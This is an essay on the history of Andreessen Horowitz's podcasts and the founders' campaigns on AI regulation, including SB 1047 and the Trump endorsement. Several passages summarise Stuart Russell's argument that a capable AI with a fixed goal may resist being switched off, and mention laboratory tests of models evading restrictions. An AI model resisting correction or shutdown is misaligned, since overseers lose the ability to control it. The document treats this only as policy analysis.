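# The a16z Podcast and the Ben and Marc Show

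## Who makes the podcasts and how they changed, 2014 to 2026

The a16z Show is a podcast about technology and business from Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded in 2009. The firm's short name, a16z, is made up of the first and last letters of its full name and the number of letters between them. The show was called the a16z Podcast until December 2025. It began in March 2014 with people from the firm talking to one another about startups and bitcoin. By September 2026 it was releasing an episode a day, many about artificial intelligence and some about what governments should do about it. The founders have also had their own podcast, the Ben and Marc Show, since 2023, and a16z now advertises about a dozen podcasts in all, on subjects from health to cryptocurrency.

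### The firm and its stake in AI rules

A venture capital firm raises money from outside investors, such as pension funds and university endowments, and buys shares in young private companies. Most of those companies return little, so the profit comes from the few that grow large and then are acquired or go public. Founders of promising startups can often choose their investors, and a firm they already know and like has an advantage, which gives venture firms a good commercial reason to publish. Y Combinator (2017), itself a startup investor, hosted the a16z editor Sonal Chokshi on its podcast and described her editorial team as part of a16z's marketing operation.

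Chokshi gave her own, less commercial explanation in an interview with Software Engineering Daily (*SED 889 Transcript*, 2019). She said the firm had a habit of writing and sharing ideas well before it hired editors. She had come from the magazine *Wired*, where she felt she was working with lagging indicators, signs of what had already happened, while investors seemed to be talking about leading ones.

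The firm has an interest in AI law because it invests in AI companies. In June 2025 the a16z Podcast ran two episodes within five days about Cluely, an AI startup, the first titled "Why We Invested In Cluely". Rules that make AI models more expensive to build lower the value of the companies that build them, and rules that discourage developers from giving models away raise costs for the many startups that make products out of other people's models. The firm calls startups "Little Tech" to distinguish their interests from those of large technology companies, which can more easily pay for lawyers and compliance staff.

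a16z's show notes for each episode include a warning that the firm and its affiliates "may maintain investments in the companies discussed". The warning seems to date from May 2023. In the archive of show notes at MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast The a16z Show*, the original notes for 15 May lack it and those for 22 May have it. The wording is the same for every episode, so listeners have to look elsewhere to find out whether the firm owns part of a particular guest's company. A financial interest doesn't make the arguments on the shows wrong, since people tend to invest in technologies they believe in, and the belief may well have come first.

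Two distinctions come up repeatedly in those arguments, and one is about who holds the model. An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists mostly of numbers called parameters, or weights, often hundreds of billions of them, which training has adjusted until the model gives useful answers. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can publish them as an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and alter. Speakers on the shows usually say "open source", which is a looser use of the term, since a developer may publish the weights but keep the training data and code private.

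A startup can build on an open-weight model without paying a supplier for each use or risking that the supplier cuts it off. The same freedom worries people concerned with safety, because a developer cannot recall a model after publishing it, and a user with some skill can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

The other distinction is between regulating models and regulating uses. Model-level regulation puts duties on whoever builds or releases a model, such as testing it for dangerous abilities first. Use-level regulation applies to what people do with the model. For example, fraud committed with a cloned voice is still fraud, and a bank that screens borrowers with AI is still liable for discrimination. Those who prefer to regulate uses argue that a general tool has countless applications, nearly all harmless, and that existing law already covers most of the harmful ones. Those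 who prefer to regulate models answer that some harms would be so large that punishing them afterward would not be enough, and that only the developer can test or repair a model beforehand.

Open-weight models make this disagreement much sharper. A developer who is held responsible for what strangers do with a model has little reason to publish it, because the developer can't control it after release. Such a duty could stop open releases without banning them, which was a central worry in the fight over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill.

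### Sonal Chokshi's show, 2014 to 2020

a16z's own dated list of episodes starts on 6 March 2014 with "The Rise of Full Stack Startups", a conversation between Chris Dixon, Balaji Srinivasan and Benedict Evans, all then at the firm. Chokshi told Software Engineering Daily that she believed the podcast was Dixon's idea, that Kim Milosevich and Michael Copeland helped to get it going, and that the plan was to record something like hallway conversations. She joined about three months later and soon took over the production.

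She ran the show as an editor, and her team edited the recordings heavily. She called it "not a cult of personality show", and contrasted it with Joe Rogan's, whose audience comes for Rogan himself. She said that in the early days she would release five episodes a week on unrelated subjects and let listeners pick the one or two that interested them, so that each subject brought in its own audience. The firm's list confirms this pace for some weeks, such as the first full week of January 2016, but a typical month in those years has between four and eight episodes. She named an August 2016 episode about emojis as the heart of the podcast. It covered the committee process for getting a dumpling emoji into the standard set, and what a company gains or loses by drawing its own versions of emojis.

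For the 500th episode, on 26 November 2019, a colleague interviewed Chokshi about how the team made the podcast. *How We Podcast* (Chokshi and Chan, 2019) covers how the team chose subjects and turned ideas into episodes, whether guests prepared or had a script, and what equipment the team used. It also covers the team's positions on verbal tics, swearing and people who talk too fast, along with some failed experiments. Chokshi called the approach "editorial content marketing", meaning that the team published useful material to attract customers but aimed for the standards of a magazine.

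The size of the show's audience is hard to establish. Chokshi said in 2019 that it ranked "pretty high up" in listens per episode, and that book publishers had confirmed to her that an appearance increased sales, but she gave no number.

AI was one subject among many in these years, and the guests had quite different views of it. The guest on 17 September 2015 was Adam Thierer, a policy researcher who had published *Permissionless Innovation* the year before. The title refers to the view that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that regulators should wait for evidence of harm instead of demanding proof of safety in advance. Anyone who applies that view to AI will lean towards regulating its uses.

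On 16 January 2020, Frank Chen of a16z talked with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in an episode called "Controlling AI". Russell had just published *Human Compatible*, a book on why advanced AI could escape human control. He argues that a very capable machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist correction, because it can't reach its goal if someone switches it off. His remedy is to build machines that remain uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them. This remedy concerns the design of the model itself, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only uses of AI need attention. Other episodes covered the program that beat a champion at the board game Go (March 2016), the historian Yuval Harari's ideas about technologically enhanced humans (February 2017) and the language model GPT-3 (July 2020). The episodes from this period range across topics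 as a technology magazine would, and show little sign of a campaign about AI law.

The podcast still hosted politicians. Kamala Harris and Todd Young, both then new US senators, appeared on consecutive days in June 2017, and Pete Buttigieg, then a mayor, appeared that December. In September 2020 the firm turned the podcast into a network. Chokshi (2020), in *Announcing the a16z Podcast Network*, introduced Bio Eats World, a twice-weekly programme on biology, alongside the main show and 16 Minutes, a short news programme she had started the year before. She said that the firm wanted to be people's "go-to place" for understanding the future and that the podcasts were "about influence as well".

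Her example was a US senator who, she said, got in touch after listening to an episode. She said he was "so intrigued" by an idea from the firm's founder that he moved it to the top of his list of things to tackle, as a possible bill for the coming session. She did not name the senator or the episode, or say what the idea was or whether a bill followed, so the story is very weak evidence that the podcast changed a law. It is better evidence of the firm's intentions, because it shows that three years before the firm's founders began to campaign on AI, the person in charge of the podcast already counted a legislator's attention among its successes.

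### The relaunch and the founders' own programme, 2021 to 2024

The main show then nearly stopped. The firm's list has one episode for September 2021 and none between 21 February and 4 May 2022. It has 23 from January to October 2022, but many of them look like repeats. For instance, an episode with Virginia Postrel on textiles had first appeared in October 2020, and a conversation with Ross Andersen about geo-engineering in 2017.

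On 7 November 2022 a new host, Steph Smith, announced "The a16z Podcast Returns". Three episodes followed two days later, including one with Andreessen on why technology still matters and one on AI and people who make a living from online content. OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks later, and AI soon took up much more of the programme. In the summer of 2023 Smith and Guido Appenzeller made three episodes on AI chips and the cost of computing, and in September the show ran discussions with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mira Murati, then at OpenAI. MyPodcastData's copies of the show notes from 2023 and 2024 direct listeners to Smith as "our host". Her name last appears in the firm's list on 26 March 2025.

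In April 2024, the firm launched AI + a16z, a podcast about AI. a16z (2024) said it would cover the firm's thinking on models, cybersecurity and the tools for building with generative AI, with engineers and founders as guests. It was more technical than the main show. One of its first two episodes was about open-source AI, with Percy Liang of Stanford, Mitchell Baker of Mozilla and Jim Zemlin of the Linux Foundation.

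Andreessen and Horowitz had meanwhile started the Ben and Marc Show, released as both video and audio. The two men usually talk to each other at length, sometimes answering listeners' questions and sometimes with a guest. They had tried this format on the main podcast, for example in "Ben and Marc Explain (Practically) Everything" in August 2014 and "One on One with Marc and Ben" in February 2021. The show's first episode, on 2 August 2023, was about the film *Oppenheimer* and communism. Later episodes covered universities, Hollywood, cryptocurrency and how to build a startup, and one in October 2023 discussed Andreessen's essay praising technological progress.

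The list at a16z's *The Ben & Marc Show Podcast* had 31 different episodes as of June 2026. Seventeen date from 2024, a presidential election year, and several of those are about politics, judging by their titles, including the July episode on the founders' support for Donald Trump. The list probably misdates an episode with the writer Packy McCormick. It gives 15 January 2025, but the main show ran an episode with the same four speakers on 15 January 2026, and one of them, Erik Torenberg, otherwise appears in the firm's lists only once before late April 2025, as a guest in 2015. If the correct year is 2026, that episode was the programme's last up to June 2026. The founders have continued to appear on the main show, together in June 2026 for an episode on "the new rules of media" and again in October with Dixon.

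### Torenberg and the "new media" strategy, 2025 to 2026

Torenberg had been a guest on the podcast in October 2015. That episode, *A Podcast about Podcasts* (Hoover, Mars and colleagues, 2015), discussed how listeners find shows and what makes a good one. He went on to found a media company, Turpentine. At a16z he became a general partner, one of the senior people who decide on investments, and he also runs the firm's marketing and hosts its main show.

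Torenberg and the founders have spoken openly about their aims. In *New Media*, an episode of the Ben and Marc Show, Horowitz, Andreessen and Torenberg (2025) dated the technology industry's break with the press to 2017 and argued that podcasters now set the political agenda, as pundits used to. They also said that audiences prefer authenticity to polish, and that media is splitting into very short clips that spread quickly and very long conversations that go deep. In February 2026, Torenberg, Horowitz and Andreessen (2026) turned these ideas into working rules in *a16z's New Media Playbook*: going on the offensive, putting individuals ahead of the corporate brand, and moving fast.

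Chokshi's method was nearly the opposite. She edited heavily, kept personalities in the background and wanted the subject to draw listeners. Episode titles named topics in 2014, such as "The Future Of Television", but by 2026 many began with a person's name, often Andreessen's or Horowitz's.

Speed also led to a new format, Monitoring the Situation (MTS). Torenberg and two colleagues, Katherine Boyle and Eddy Lazzarin, recorded the first episode on 27 September 2025, and two more followed within about two weeks. By spring 2026 it was a live programme. Theo Jaffee and Sofia Puccini's interview with Clément Delangue, the head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, appeared in the main show's list on 22 May 2026 under the label "MTS Live". They also conducted many of the main show's interviews on AI policy that summer and autumn.

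Between 5 and 7 December 2025, a16z changed the podcast's name to "the a16z Show". Its notes for the 5 December episode still use "the a16z Podcast", but the new title was on Apple's podcast service by 7 December, and the closing lines of the 8 December notes use it too. The old name remained in other parts of the notes for a while.

The main show's output has risen sharply. The firm's list has two main-show episodes for September 2024, 17 for September 2025 and 30 for September 2026, one for every day of the month. (The list has 31 entries for September 2026, but one is a duplicate.) October 2026 has 29.

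The firm's list is incomplete. It lacks an episode of 2 June 2023 about making cheese from soybeans that appears on MyPodcastData, so the true number for September 2024 could be higher than two. The recent totals also include a good deal of reused material. The episode of 12 September 2026 was a partner's appearance on an outside programme, *Lenny's Podcast*, and in July 2026 the show reran a 2025 conversation with David Sacks. Subscribers received roughly an episode a day, but fewer of these were new conversations.

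## The case for AI and against California's SB 1047, 2023 to mid-2024

The founders began to campaign on AI about six months after ChatGPT appeared. Their first big statement was Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), an essay of nearly 7,000 words that a16z published on 6 June. Andreessen discussed it the next day with Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, and the a16z Podcast released the recording on 16 June as *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023). In a16z's video of the conversation, Andreessen also said that consumers and small businesses had taken up AI before large companies and governments, the reverse of the usual order.

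### "Why AI Will Save the World"

Andreessen argues that human intelligence improves nearly every outcome in life, from health to income, so a technology that adds to it should improve those outcomes further. He promises every child an AI tutor, every scientist and artist an assistant, and every leader an adviser. He expects faster economic growth and new medicines, and he thinks wars will kill fewer people because commanders will make better decisions.

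Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar, posted an annotated copy of Andreessen's essay online. He objects that human intelligence also produced weapons, and that countries at war often want to kill a lot of people. In his best note, he points out that Andreessen calls the AI tutor "infinitely compassionate" but says a few pages later that AI is only mathematics and code, and can't want anything. Andreessen could answer that a program can behave patiently without feeling patience. That seems right, but a program can then also behave as if it had a goal without wanting anything, and the argument that AI could cause extinction requires only that behavior.

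Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argues that evolution shaped animals to fight for survival, while people build, own and control AI. In his view, AI has no goals because it isn't alive, and it won't come to life any more than a toaster will. He also calls the fear unscientific, because those who hold it can't say what would prove them wrong, and compares them to an apocalyptic cult.

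But the argument for extinction risk doesn't require a machine to be alive. A chess program isn't alive, yet it will take its opponent's queen if that helps it win. Stuart Russell argues, without appealing to life or evolution, that a machine may resist being switched off if it is very capable and its objective differs from what its developers want. Andreessen would have to show that such a system can't arise or that its owners can always correct it, but he only asserts that people control AI.

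*Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from Point Nine, another venture capital firm, complains that Andreessen psychoanalyzes his opponents and gives the danger itself one sentence. That is a little unfair, because his demand for a test is a real argument. In 2023 few people warning about AI could say at what point a model would become dangerous, and a plausible mechanism doesn't show how likely the outcome is. But laboratories can test parts of their argument, such as whether a model evades restrictions or resists being shut down. Andreessen offers no test for his own forecast that AI won't destroy the world.

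He sorts the supporters of regulation into two groups, using names that economists took from Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. "Baptists" sincerely believe that new rules will prevent a disaster. "Bootleggers" make money from the rules, as smugglers did from the ban. In AI, he says, the bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to protect a few large companies from startups and open source. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, citing the Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010, after which the largest banks grew larger.

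Large companies do sometimes turn regulation to their advantage, which is a good reason to read a proposed rule closely. But that doesn't settle whether the danger is real, and Andreessen accepts that he has to answer the arguments on their merits. He also counts people whose job is to study AI risk as bootleggers. Jacobs followed one of his links and found Stanford researchers who had reported many benefits of AI along with some concerns. If being paid to study AI risk makes someone a bootlegger, Andreessen is hardly neutral either, because he is an investor who would lose money from regulation. TIME reported, citing The Information, that his firm backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023.

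On jobs, Andreessen relies on standard economics. Machines raise output per worker, prices fall, people spend what they save on other things, and new industries hire the workers whom the machines replaced. This shows that the amount of work isn't fixed, but not that people will do the new work, because AI might do that more cheaply as well. Andreessen considers this case and says that the cycle would repeat, with wages rising each time. But wages wouldn't necessarily rise, because by his own account employers pay workers according to the value they add, and that value could fall even while the economy grows.

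On inequality, he argues that the owner of a technology earns most by selling it to everyone, so prices fall until everyone has it. His example is Tesla, which started with an expensive sports car and moved on to cheaper models. This supports his point about access to the product but doesn't help his case much on wealth, since he notes that the plan made Elon Musk the richest man in the world.

He also fears that rules against harmful output will grow into censorship, as he thinks they did on social media. He grants that some limits are unavoidable, such as those on child pornography, but expects governments and activists to keep asking for more. That worry is reasonable, but he is wrong to say that "AI alignment" is the term used by people worried about such social harms. Researchers worried about extinction had used it for years to mean making AI systems do what people intend. He predicts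 in the same passage that AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world", which would make it more important that AI systems do what people intend.

Andreessen accepts two risks as real. One is that criminals and hostile governments will use AI, which he would address by enforcing existing laws and using AI to build defenses. The other is that China will dominate the technology. He wants the United States and its allies to win the AI race, and he also wants no regulatory barriers to open-source AI. These aims partly conflict, since a Chinese laboratory can download an American open-weight model. The success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, complicated the argument in 2025.

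### "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"

Andreessen's next essay, published on 16 October 2023, was more about technology and markets in general than about AI. He wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths, and that deaths which a blocked AI system could have prevented were "a form of murder". Near the end he listed enemies, meaning ideas and not people, including existential risk, tech ethics, and trust and safety. His claim about deaths counts people who could die because a cure from AI was delayed, but not those who could die if a system developed in haste fails or is misused. The argument needs an estimate of both.

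Horowitz and Andreessen discussed the essay five days later on the Ben and Marc Show, in *Why It’s Time to Be A Techno-Optimist* (2023), answering questions sent in on X. The main podcast ran the conversation on 25 October. a16z rereleased it in January 2026, along with the conversation with Casado.

Andreessen is more careful on the show than in the essay. The first questioner asked what "effective pessimism", a way to reduce risks without a moral panic, would look like. According to the transcript in StationLM's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2026), he replied that this was "really tough". He said he wasn't a utopian, and that people had used virtually every technology for both good and bad. Unlike pessimists, he would support a technology by default and deal with problems as they arise. He thinks people who start from the problems drift towards extreme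 policies.

Horowitz then quoted Andy Grove, the former head of Intel, who said that asking whether the microprocessor was good or bad was like asking the same of steel. Grove meant that nobody can hold back progress. Andreessen disagreed because he thinks governments held back civilian nuclear power, which he called the biggest policy mistake of his lifetime. The United States never banned nuclear power and still gets nearly a fifth of its electricity from it, but new construction largely stopped, and coal plants killed far more people through air pollution than reactors did. The example shows that caution can be deadly, but it also undercuts the claim in his June essay that only a totalitarian state could hold back AI, though governments can find reactors much more easily than code.

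Another of his examples is wrong. Replying to a critic in TechCrunch who had asked when he last spoke to a poor person, he said that free markets help the poorest most. He later added that more people have smartphones and internet access than have electricity or running water at home. According to estimates by the World Bank and the International Telecommunication Union, about nine in ten people had electricity in 2023, while about two in three used the internet. His broader point, that phones and internet access have become much cheaper and spread very widely, still holds.

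The founders also discussed whether society should listen when inventors warn about their own technology. They thought inventors are often bad at predicting how people will use their inventions, and so shouldn't have special authority over policy. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the warnings of famous AI scientists settle the matter, but it applies equally to Andreessen, who became known as an inventor of the web browser.

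Critics were divided, mostly along predictable lines. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) described most of the manifesto as an explanation of Andreessen's faith in technology and dislike of regulation, but said he "jumps the shark" near the end. Meyer (2023), in Fortune's *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, rejected his claim that it was neither. Pethokoukis (2023), who had just published a book with a similar message, said in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism* that he couldn't find a word he disagreed with.

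### Mistral and the case for open models

In December 2023 the a16z Podcast interviewed Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, a French company that had become known that autumn for publishing the weights of small, capable models. Mensch was then also prominent in the dispute over the European Union's AI Act, and argued that the law should cover products, not the underlying models.

a16z had a direct interest in his success. On 11 December Mistral announced that the firm had led an investment round of about €385 million, which valued the company at roughly $2 billion. Going by those figures the whole round bought about a fifth of Mistral, so a16z's own stake was smaller than that. Andreessen also sat on the board of Meta, the largest American publisher of open-weight models.

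Anjney Midha, a general partner at a16z, became the firm's main advocate of open models on its podcasts. He took part in an early episode of AI + a16z, "Making the Most of Open Source AI". Two months later, in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) argued that when Mistral or Meta publishes a model's weights, startups can build on an investment they could never have made themselves. He added that today's AI wouldn't exist without open source, because Google published the transformer, the design behind current language models, and OpenAI developed it further.

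The argument about startups is convincing. The historical argument is less convincing, because Google mainly published a research paper in 2017. Publishing a method lets others build a model if they have the money and skill, while publishing weights gives everyone the finished model, including people whom no developer would accept as customers. A person could easily favor publishing methods and hesitate over publishing weights. In the edited transcript, Midha named Mistral as an example without saying that his firm owned part of it.

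### The episode on SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill required developers of the largest AI models to assess whether a model could cause a catastrophe and take precautions against one. It defined catastrophe narrowly, as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model acting on its own in ways that would be crimes if a person did the same; or harm of comparable severity. The state senate passed the bill 32 to 1 on 21 May.

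The a16z Podcast responded on 6 June with a 32-minute episode, Midha and Harris's *California’s Senate Bill 1047* (2024), in which Derrick Harris, an editor at the firm, interviewed Midha. Midha said that founders and investors felt "blindsided". Wiener had published an outline of the bill the previous September, but quite possibly few startups had noticed.

They first criticized the compute threshold. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which no known model had reached. Midha compared this to judging a car by the steel that went into it. He said that as methods improved, models trained with far less computing would match the abilities of a 10^26 model, so the threshold would soon catch small developers. But models that needed less computing would fall below a fixed threshold. He had a point about the version the Senate passed, which also covered any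 model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, but an amendment on 5 June, the day before the episode, removed that clause.

Harris added that an Apple Macintosh G4 from the 1990s would have counted as a national security threat under the bill's parameters, and Midha called this "a great historical example". The claim is wrong, because the G4 could do about a billion operations per second and would have needed around three billion years to do 10^26 of them. But the computer did run into American export limits in 1999, so it is a good example of Midha's larger point that fixed technical limits go out of date.

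The June amendment also restricted the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Midha asked whether this included salaries, data or earlier training runs, and said that startups would have to work out the answers. The amended text counted only the cost of computing power, at average cloud prices, so the law would cover fewer models of a given size as computing became cheaper. Very few startups spend $100 million on training one model, though a16z invests in some that might.

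Midha said that developers would have to prove that their models "can't possibly be used" for harm, and would be liable for "any misuse", even by someone who had modified the model. The bill's standard was "reasonable assurance", which a later amendment explained did not mean certainty, and it covered only catastrophic harms. A developer who couldn't give that assurance before training could still go ahead with safeguards in place. Midha's complaint about modified models was much stronger. The senate's version made the original developer responsible for later versions of a model, with no clear limit. It also required developers to be able to shut their models down, which nobody can do to copies that other people have already downloaded. The June amendment limited both duties.

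Midha compared the bill to holding a carmaker liable for accidents in cars that drivers had modified. But carmakers are liable for defective brakes and must meet safety standards before they sell a car. Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer", which would hold model developers to a much lower standard than carmakers.

His claim about prison was partly true. The bill required developers to certify some statements to a new state agency under penalty of perjury, so a person who lied could in principle go to jail. In California perjury means knowingly stating something false, so an honest mistake about a model's abilities wouldn't qualify. Midha nevertheless said that no rational founder or academic would "risk jail time or financial ruin" to advance the field. Wiener objected to this kind of claim in a public letter to a16z and Y Combinator in July. He also answered the prediction that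 startups would leave the state, pointing out that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based.

Midha predicted that the bill would leave open-source research in the United States "completely crushed". Few open-source developers could have reached the threshold, so a direct effect of that size is hard to believe. An indirect effect was more likely. If Meta had decided that publishing its largest models was too risky, every startup that used them would have suffered, even those the bill didn't cover.

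At the end of the episode, Midha told listeners to read the bill, call their state assembly representative before the August vote, and post about it on Twitter, where he said legislators pay attention. This was a change from the 2010s, when the podcast hosted politicians but seldom asked its audience to lobby them.

### The amendments and the veto

Wiener amended the bill again in August, largely in response to the AI company Anthropic. He removed the perjury provision and the proposed agency, replaced "reasonable assurance" with the more familiar legal standard of "reasonable care", and limited the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Under the new text, a developer who fine-tuned someone else's model became responsible for the result only after spending more than $10 million on the fine-tuning.

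Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, discussed it that month on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He called it fairly modest and thought many opponents feared it mainly as a first step towards shutting down AI development. Midha's remarks fit this reading, since he had warned that other states would copy California and that the fight would become national.

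The Assembly passed the bill in late August by about three to one, despite the calls Midha had asked for. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He said in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

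Newsom's first reason is nearly the reverse of Midha's complaint, since Midha feared that the bill would reach small developers and Newsom objected that it left them out. His second reason is close to a16z's view that governments should regulate uses of AI. Newsom also said that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, while Midha had called such concerns "largely science fiction". Newsom came closer to a16z's position at a Salesforce conference twelve days before the veto, when he worried about a chilling effect on the open-source community in particular.

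The firm had made that argument early and loudly, and probably helped make it familiar by September. But Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress, and Newsom had more reason to listen to them than to a podcast. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, had published an article against the bill in August, warning that it would harm open-source development and academic research. a16z had invested in her startup, World Labs. When Newsom announced the veto, he named her as one of the experts who would help the state write something better.

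## The Trump endorsement, DeepSeek and chip exports, July 2024 to August 2025

While SB 1047 was still before the California Assembly, the founders turned to national politics. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, published on 5 July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policies "the #1 threat to Little Tech". They promised to support politicians who helped startups and oppose those who didn't, regardless of their party or positions on other issues.

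They argue that America's economic and military power depends on its technology, and that startups have always led the way in developing it. But they say successful startups grow into large companies and then use regulation against newcomers. Andreessen had made the same complaint a year earlier about the "bootleggers" in AI. As evidence of the damage, they say productivity growth is lower after fifty years of computers than it was before the 1970s. Productivity growth has slowed, but economists disagree about why. Some think electricity and the combustion engine were more useful inventions than the computer.

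The interests of Little Tech and Big Tech also overlap. In the same essay, the founders objected to antitrust policy that stops large companies from buying startups, because such sales are one of the main ways venture investors get their money back. Andreessen was still on Meta's board. On 1 November, the founders published a joint statement with Microsoft's leaders, asking governments to regulate the misuse of AI, and to do so only where the benefits exceed the costs.

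### The endorsement

On 16 July, three days after a gunman shot at Trump, Horowitz and Andreessen compared the two candidates' policies and endorsed Trump in *Trump Vs. Biden* (2024), a 90-minute episode of the Ben and Marc Show. Horowitz apologized to his mother on air. According to SiliconANGLE's *Co-founders of Andreessen Horowitz give full support to Trump campaign* (2024), he said the choice was all about technology and claimed no expertise in other areas of government.

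Andreessen's "final straw" was Biden's proposal that households worth more than $100 million pay a tax of at least 25% a year on their income, including increases in the value of assets they hadn't sold. *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Andreessen feared founders would have to keep selling shares to pay tax on paper gains. He thought people would then take jobs at Google instead, and venture capital would be over. But the Treasury's proposal let people with less than a fifth of their wealth in tradable assets leave out the gains on everything else and pay later, with an added charge. The tax could still have cost founders a lot, but it wouldn't have forced most of them to sell early, and Congress had shown no sign of passing it.

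The founders accused the Securities and Exchange Commission of trying to destroy the crypto industry through case-by-case enforcement without clear rules. Andreessen called this "a brutal assault". Hetzner replies that the industry had invited some of the scrutiny, above all through the fraud at the exchange FTX.

On AI, they criticized Biden's executive order of October 2023. Andreessen said it would create "an OPEC of AI", a cartel of the few companies with the largest computers. The order did single out those companies, but mainly by requiring them to report to the government. A developer training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to disclose this and share the results of its safety tests, but didn't need a license. Since this duty fell only on the largest companies, it seems unlikely to have protected them from startups. The founders had better reason to worry that licensing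 might come next, since Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked the Senate in 2023 to require it for powerful models.

Andreessen also said he had told officials at the White House that regulating AI as a technology, rather than regulating its applications, would end up restricting mathematics. He said they answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and could do the same to any mathematics that was "leading in a bad direction". The government did classify a great deal of weapons research, but most nuclear physics stayed public. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, later attacked the premise that AI is only mathematics. Fortune (2024) quotes him as replying that a brain is just math too, and so is the whole universe.

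The founders had dined with Trump for three hours at his golf club in New Jersey about ten days earlier. *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (Masnick, 2026), a Techdirt article, quotes long passages about the dinner from the episode. According to Horowitz, Trump told them that AI was "very scary" but that America had to win, because a world in which China won would be very bad. Horowitz preferred this to the White House's "very complicated" view. He compared Biden's policy to outlawing cars because somebody might one day build one that goes 500 miles an hour. The comparison would be a good objection to a ban, but Biden's order didn't ban any model.

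Andreessen read out the Republican platform's promise to repeal the order and said he and Horowitz had "confirmed" it with Trump. Masnick says Trump rewrote part of his platform after the dinner. That may be true of other parts, but Trump had already promised at a rally in December 2023, seven months before the dinner, to cancel the order.

Masnick thinks the real reason for the endorsement was access. The founders complained on the show that Biden wouldn't see them and that Gary Gensler, who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, had ignored at least six requests for a meeting. They also spoke warmly of outings with Trump's family. But they already had considerable access to the Biden administration, having met his chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary. They seem to have cared about both policy and who listened to them, and it is impossible to tell from the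 episode which mattered more.

### Around the election

In October, Horowitz told his staff that he and his wife would make a "significant" donation to Kamala Harris, who had replaced Biden as the candidate. Fortune (2024) reported that the couple had known Harris for years. StationLM's notes on a later episode of the a16z Show put the gift at $5 million. Andreessen continued to support Trump and gave at least $4.5 million to groups backing him, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*.

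The Ben and Marc Show returned to AI and politics just before the vote. a16z lists an episode on AI, robotics and "the New Global Arms Race" for 29 October and another on AI policy, safety and censorship for 5 November, election day. The next episode, on 12 November, was titled "Trump is About to Change Everything For Tech Startups". Trump met the founders' main demand on AI when he revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office.

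### What Biden's officials said about AI

After the election Andreessen told a more dramatic version of the White House story. In December 2024 he told the journalist Bari Weiss that the May meetings had been "absolutely horrifying" and that officials had told him "don't fund AI startups". TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) pointed out that nobody knew who else was in the room or how they remembered the meetings. In another interview Andreessen said that senior officials planned to limit AI to two or three large companies under direct government control, with no startups.

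Ben Buchanan, Biden's former special adviser on AI, heard a recording of that second account on Ezra Klein's podcast in March 2025. In the episode, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, he said he had met Andreessen once and that Andreessen had raised concerns about startups and competition. He didn't directly deny that anyone had made the remarks. He pointed to the administration's record, including the order's section on competition and a July 2024 report that found no evidence yet to justify restricting open-weight models. The White House had also held a listening session on competition in AI in January 2024, attended by officials from the antitrust agencies (White House, 2024).

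Altman, whose company would presumably have been one of the two or three, told Weiss that he didn't think the story was true. Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* reported that he had been in meetings with the administration and other AI companies and had never heard anything like it. He also said he doubted the administration was competent enough to carry out such a plan. Altman had an interest in denying that his company was part of a cartel, but by then he had little reason to protect Biden.

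Horowitz's version from July suggests how both sides could be mostly honest. He said White House officials were confident that startups wouldn't be important and that only a few companies would be able to field big models. That was a common forecast in 2024, because training the best models was becoming so expensive. Buchanan also told Klein that the economics of AI favored large companies, though he said the administration had pushed against this. An investor in startups could easily hear such a forecast as a plan, particularly if the official also wanted to regulate the few companies that remained. But that doesn't explain an instruction not to fund startups. Andreessen's word is the only evidence for that instruction, and the administration's published policies suggest the opposite.

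The story spread again in 2026. A 23 February episode of the a16z Show with Horowitz had "Classified Physics" in its title. Days later David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, replied "True" to an old video of Andreessen's account and said that Biden's AI staff had gone on to work for Anthropic. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site, counted nearly 60 million views. Sacks was a private investor in 2024, so his endorsement adds no evidence about what officials said.

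### Trump's restrictions on AI models

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order from Trump's government to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Biden's government had never attempted this. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the company had to switch the models off for every customer to comply.

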